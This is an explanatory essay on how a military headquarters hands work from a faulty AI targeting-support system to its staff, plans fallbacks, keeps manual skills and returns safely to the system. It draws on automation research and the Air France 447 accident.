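Once an officer decides to take control, the staff have to move work from the software to people while keeping track of who decides what. In an invented example, staff at a headquarters discover at 02:00 that their decision-support system has been showing friendly vehicles several kilometres from their actual positions. Forty recommendations are waiting for review, and the radios still work.

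### The handover, step by step

The senior targeting officer first announces the change on every channel the staff use: "We are off the system from 02:04. Do not act on its proposals." Each section repeats the message back, because an analyst who misses it will keep approving targets. An enemy could fake the announcement. According to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), the opposing force at the US Army's National Training Center has used AI-generated voices of visiting commanders to issue false orders. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025), a sample plan for a fictional war in Europe, guards against this with a two-word challenge and response that changes daily.

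The officer then names who takes over each task: "Captain Reyes approves strikes until 06:00. Lieutenant Holm tracks friendly positions." If the officer says only "we have control", two people may assign weapons to the same target while nobody tracks friendly positions. Each person named also needs to be free to do the task, because a captain already on the radio with three units has no attention left for approving strikes.

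Next, the staff freeze the 40 pending recommendations, including any that an officer has approved but no crew has carried out. Someone also has to call the gun crews, because freezing the list on the screen does not stop a proposal that has already reached them through another application. The freeze needs an exception for targets that are about to attack friendly troops, since a delay could get those troops killed.

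The staff rebuild the picture by starting with an empty map and adding only what a person or sensor has confirmed since the fault began, with the time beside each mark. Under pressure they will be tempted to copy the old screen onto paper, but its false positions would then look like the staff's own work, and nobody would think to question them.

The officer also slows the pace by telling superiors how many targets the cell can now handle in an hour. This fails if superiors keep demanding the old number, because reviewers can reach it only by skipping checks. Finally, the cell calls neighbouring units to compare positions, planned strikes and the state of their systems. A neighbour who still trusts the faulty map may be about to fire on a vehicle that the cell has just located by radio. At the training centre, units that lost their digital maps made uncoordinated moves, and the opposing force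 defeated them one at a time.

### Out of the loop

People who have watched a system work for hours are poorly prepared to carry out these steps. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) restates. People take over less often when a system is more reliable, so they have less practice when they must. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a related effect in 1995 by having participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had understood the situation less well while the system worked took longer to decide without it. The researchers attributed this mostly to the shift from working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

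*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly describing an information loop rather than a control loop. Their result therefore applies to decision support, even though an officer formally makes every decision. An officer who clicks to approve each target stays in the control loop but may have no idea why the last ten targets were on the list.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that automation improved routine work but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely when a system chose actions as well as analysing information, so a tool that ranks weapons is riskier than one that only analyses information. Software developers who supervise AI coding agents report a similar problem, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes them as losing touch with code they have to review.

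Researchers have measured takeovers most precisely in automated driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning and most safely with seven, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Real cars may give much less warning. In road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two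 cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane.

These times do not apply to a headquarters, because a driver can look up and see the road, whereas a targeting cell may need an hour of radio calls to learn where its own units are. The sequence probably does apply, since people can act before they have control and have control before they understand what is happening. An officer who approves a strike one minute after taking over has shown only a quick reaction. Operators who supervise ships from a control room on land are a closer comparison than drivers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that during a handover, sensor data may arrive too fast and in too great a volume for them to process. This is a reason for a command post to hand over one task at a time. It also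 supports a design rule quoted in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), that a warning of failure should give users the time they need to adjust.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, records that the captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected with an alarm at 2:10:05. One co-pilot said, "I have the controls."

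The alarm alerted the crew that they had to fly the aircraft themselves, but no message showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The investigators think this could lead pilots to fear flying too fast, when the danger was flying too slowly.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous warning began for a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned 97 seconds after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the first alarm, and everyone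 on board died. The original fault had made each airspeed display wrong for about a minute at most before the stall disrupted the readings again.

A headquarters could repeat several of the crew's mistakes. The flight director, a pair of bars on the cockpit display that show pilots how to steer, disappeared, then reappeared and indicated a climb. The co-pilot may have followed it without checking, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching it off. Staff who have frozen a list of targets should likewise keep the list off their screens if the software restarts by itself.

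The stall warning was also misleading when it stopped. The computers ignored the angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. An officer who takes the end of an alarm as proof that a fault is over could be misled in the same way.

It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had left without formally naming a replacement. The more experienced co-pilot then took the lead without either co-pilot saying so, and at one point each took the controls from the other within seconds. On the ground, the Brazilian controller expected the controller in Dakar to call if the aircraft failed to appear, while the Dakar controller was waiting to hear from a third centre. About six hours passed between the crew's next expected report and the first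 alert. A unit that takes control should therefore call its neighbours rather than wait for them to call.

The time pressure on the Air France crew is the part of the accident that applies least to military work. A headquarters can usually stop approving strikes for ten minutes, while a crew has to keep flying the aircraft. Among military tasks, only air defence and similar work leave people as little time. The accident also doesn't show that people always take over badly. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise also failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre, but they stayed close to their flight path. The Air France co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

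### The fallback plan

A fallback plan lists, in order, the other means a unit uses when its main system or link fails. American forces arrange it in four levels (PACE): primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. *Set Your PACE* (2024), a leaflet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the primary as the best and intended method and the alternate as a common but less good one. The contingency method may be slower or less reliable but can do the job, and the emergency method is the last resort. A typical plan in Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) goes from secure FM radio to satellite calls, then long-range HF radio, then an infrared strobe light or a runner.

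PACE plans usually cover communications. The headquarters in the example has its radios but has lost its AI tools, so it needs the same four levels for each task the tools performed.

| Task | Primary | Alternate | Contingency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking friendly units | Combined map from the system | Separate vehicle-tracking display | Radio reports every 30 minutes, plotted on paper | Last written plan, updated by runners |
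| Finding targets | Software searches all drone video | Analysts watch the most important feeds | Observers report by radio | Troops report what is attacking them |
| Matching weapons to targets | Ranked proposals from the system | Older fire-control software | Printed range and warhead tables | Weapons already assigned to each unit |
| Approving strikes | Named officer, on screen | Same officer, on a paper form | Same officer, by radio with a code and read-back | Local commander, in self-defence only |

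The plan also has to state how much work the unit can do at each level. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025), a paper from the research organisation MITRE, calls this "minimum viable operations". Suppose the headquarters normally handles 200 targets a day. At the alternate level, six analysts are on duty around the clock, and each target takes two person-hours to find, check and match. They can handle three an hour, or 72 a day, so the plan must specify in advance which 128 to drop. Analysts would handle targets attacking friendly troops first and buildings that will still be there next week last.

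Each change of level needs a trigger that a unit can apply alone after losing contact. Under the Modern War Institute's card, a unit makes a radio check every 15 minutes and switches to the alternate after two missed checks in a row. A link that fails just after a check could stay down for half an hour before this trigger applies, so the card adds faster ones, such as losing more than half of all data packets for ten minutes.

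Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, said in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead". He argued that switching radios by hand is useless against an enemy who jams several bands at once, and that any transmission can reveal a position. He wants a network that splits up data and sends it over many paths simultaneously. His argument is strong for communications, and the opposing force in California already sends information over all four PACE levels constantly. But such a network only carries messages, so if the targeting software is wrong or unavailable, the staff still need to know who will watch the video and where the printed tables are.

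### One cable under four plans

Having four means of working gives little protection if one fault can stop them all. In early 2024, III Armored Corps deployed to the same California training centre to command a division. A network component at the corps failed, without any enemy action, and the headquarters had no voice, data or backup link to the division for four days. Bradley and Almanza, both officers of the corps, blame plans that treat all four levels as parts of a single network in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*. Their article also promotes a contractor that supplies technical support, but the four-day outage is enough evidence of the problem. The corps' current plan for artillery messages has four separate paths, at least two of which can depend on satellites.

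Communication systems often have hidden dependencies. Sledjeski and Bristow explain that two telephone companies may use the same cable, and that satellite calls pass through ground stations that need electricity and, increasingly, cloud computing. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, western North Carolina lost 74 percent of its mobile phone sites. The state's backup radio network also had problems, partly because debris kept crews from refuelling the generators at its towers.

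A shared dependency can make total failure much more likely. If four means each fail independently 10 percent of the time, all four fail together 0.01 percent of the time (0.1⁴). If they also share a generator that fails 2 percent of the time, the unit loses all four at least 2 percent of the time, or at least 200 times as often.

To find such dependencies, the staff can list what each method needs, including power, satellites, position data, login servers and particular people, then cross out one item at a time to see which methods fail without it. In the plan above, the combined map and the separate tracking display both rely on satellite navigation, as do the radio reports if crews read their position from a receiver. Jamming satellite navigation would therefore disrupt the first three levels at once, unless the crews can work out their position on a paper map. A physical test is better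 than a list because it can reveal dependencies the staff don't know about. For example, the unit can switch off the login server on a quiet day and see what stops working.

### Loss of skill

A fallback plan also depends on people who can still do the work without the system. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published one of the first studies of experienced professionals who had become used to AI and then worked without it. At four Polish centres, 19 doctors used software that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. Before they had the software, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations. After they began using it, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in workload or patients could explain part of the drop, but the result is still a warning for imagery analysts, whose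 work is similar.

Other studies examine whether AI help keeps people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied almost a thousand Turkish school pupils and gave some of them a chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice results improved by 48 percent, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17 percent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Similarly, a young analyst who has only ever used Maven may never have learned to do the work manually.

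None of these people worked in a command post. Armed forces may not be looking for the problem. Washington Technology reported in March 2026 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat suggested the reason was the urgency of deployment.

Exercises with disconnected networks have tested communication links more than soldiers' judgment. Breaking Defense reports that the opposing force at the training centre cannot fully cut off visiting brigades. The brigades find a backup, but decisions slow down because commanders have only crackling radio calls or text messages instead of a live map. At the 4th Infantry Division's Ivy Mass exercise in spring 2026, engineers put small devices in vehicle cables to imitate jamming. In the Army press article *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026),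 an engineer says that reports of overcoming interference rose from the usual two or three to hundreds. This shows that soldiers got far more practice, but not how well they made decisions during the interference. The Army is still developing ways to simulate complicated partial failures, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). An exercise could measure judgment by giving the staff the same 50 targets with and without the tools and comparing their errors.

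How often people need to practise depends on the skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away their automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft well by hand, though they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and deciding what to do next. Staff work consists almost entirely of skills like these. A 2019 randomised trial by Anderson and colleagues compared training intervals for hospital staff learning resuscitation. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months and 15 percent of those who practised yearly.

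Bradley and Almanza want weekly practice with backup communications, and Sledjeski and Bristow suggest weekly drills of a few minutes for every shift. Neither proposal is backed by a trial, but both fit the evidence better than one large exercise a year. A targeting cell could plot positions by radio for 15 minutes each week and work without its AI tools for half a day each month. If its error rate is clearly higher at the start of the monthly session than at the end, the sessions are too far apart.

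### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Practice takes time from other training, and it can't preserve every manual task. Matei and Reed repeat a public report that Maven cut the processing of satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. At the old pace, 100 such jobs a day would take 1,200 hours, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts. A small cell could not do this by hand, however much it practised. Matei and Reed also argue that large staffs make a headquarters easier to find and attack, so keeping the extra people in reserve puts lives at risk. Practice would also preserve a bad method if people were poor at the task even before the software arrived.

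A commander can estimate the value of practising each task without the system. Suppose that 20 people each practise for one hour a week, or 1,040 hours a year in total, and that the system is down for 48 hours a year. At three targets an hour, they make 144 decisions without it. If practice lowers their error rate from 12 to 6 percent, it prevents about nine errors a year, or one for roughly every 120 hours of practice. That is a small amount of time to prevent a strike on the wrong building, but a large amount to prevent a late fuel delivery.

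For tasks with huge volumes of data, a second, simpler program on a local computer is often a better alternate. Matei and Reed's argument supports this, because they expect AI that selects the most important information to be especially useful when a network can carry little data. The local program must not share the main system's faults, and someone still has to check its output. A unit can therefore stop practising manual searches of 10,000 images, but it should keep the ability to judge one image, which its reviewers need every day even when the software works.

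The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite receivers were far more accurate than sextants. It brought the subject back in 2015 over fears of cyberattack. Unlike a satellite receiver, a sextant does not rely on a signal that can be jammed.

### Returning to the system

Suppose that at 08:00 in the example, after six hours, technicians report that they have fixed the vehicle positions. The staff will be tired and keen to have their screens back, so a named officer who did not make the repair should decide when to return to the system. That decision deserves at least as much care as the decision to roll back a faulty data link. On the Modern War Institute's card, only the division commander or the executive officer may order network staff to roll back a link, and the officer in charge of artillery and other fires must be present.

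Before returning to the system, the staff test it. They check the version, compare the positions it displays with those reported by units they can reach by radio, and ask it questions with known answers. The number of questions should depend on the stakes. If the system answers 20 out of 20 correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The staff need 59 correct answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent.

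By now there are two records of the night, one in the system and one on paper. If the staff switch the software back on without updating it first, it will work from information that is six hours out of date.

| Mismatch | Danger | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| A strike at 03:40 is only on paper | The system proposes the target again, when rescuers may be there | Enter the strike before anyone sees new proposals |
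| The 40 frozen recommendations are only in the system | Someone approves one that rests on false positions | Withdraw all 40 and let the system start afresh |
| The records put a vehicle in different places | The staff trust whichever entry looks newer | Ask the crew |
| A convoy appears in both records under different names | The map shows two convoys | Merge the entries after confirming with the convoy |

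Late entries need to show both when the event happened and when staff typed the entry, so that a position from 02:30 does not look current at 08:15. Staff should add these entries to the audit log without changing earlier ones. They can easily create duplicates that are hard to spot. In Modern War Institute's *Prologue*, the story that accompanies the sample card, escorts wait for convoys that appear twice on a screen, although only one of each exists.

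The staff then review the 18 decisions they made by hand, starting with any they can still reverse, such as an approved strike that no crew has launched. They can also run the restored system on the same 18 cases and compare the results, giving it only the data available at the time so that the comparison is fair. Eighteen cases are too few to show whether the staff or the system performs better, but a disagreement may reveal a mistake by either one while the staff still remember their reasons.

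The unit returns to using the system in stages. For the first few hours the system runs while people keep deciding without it, and an analyst notes where its advice differs from their decisions. The staff then accept its advice on tasks where an error does little harm, such as fuel planning, and later its proposals for fixed targets far from friendly forces. Strikes near friendly troops come last, because false positions were why people took over. If the fault returns, the unit goes back one stage. At each stage the officer again announces the change, says who decides, and tells the neighbouring units, some of which may still be plotting positions on paper. Any powers the commander lent to junior officers during the outage end at a stated time, so that a lieutenant isn't still approving strikes by radio while a captain approves the same ones on the screen.
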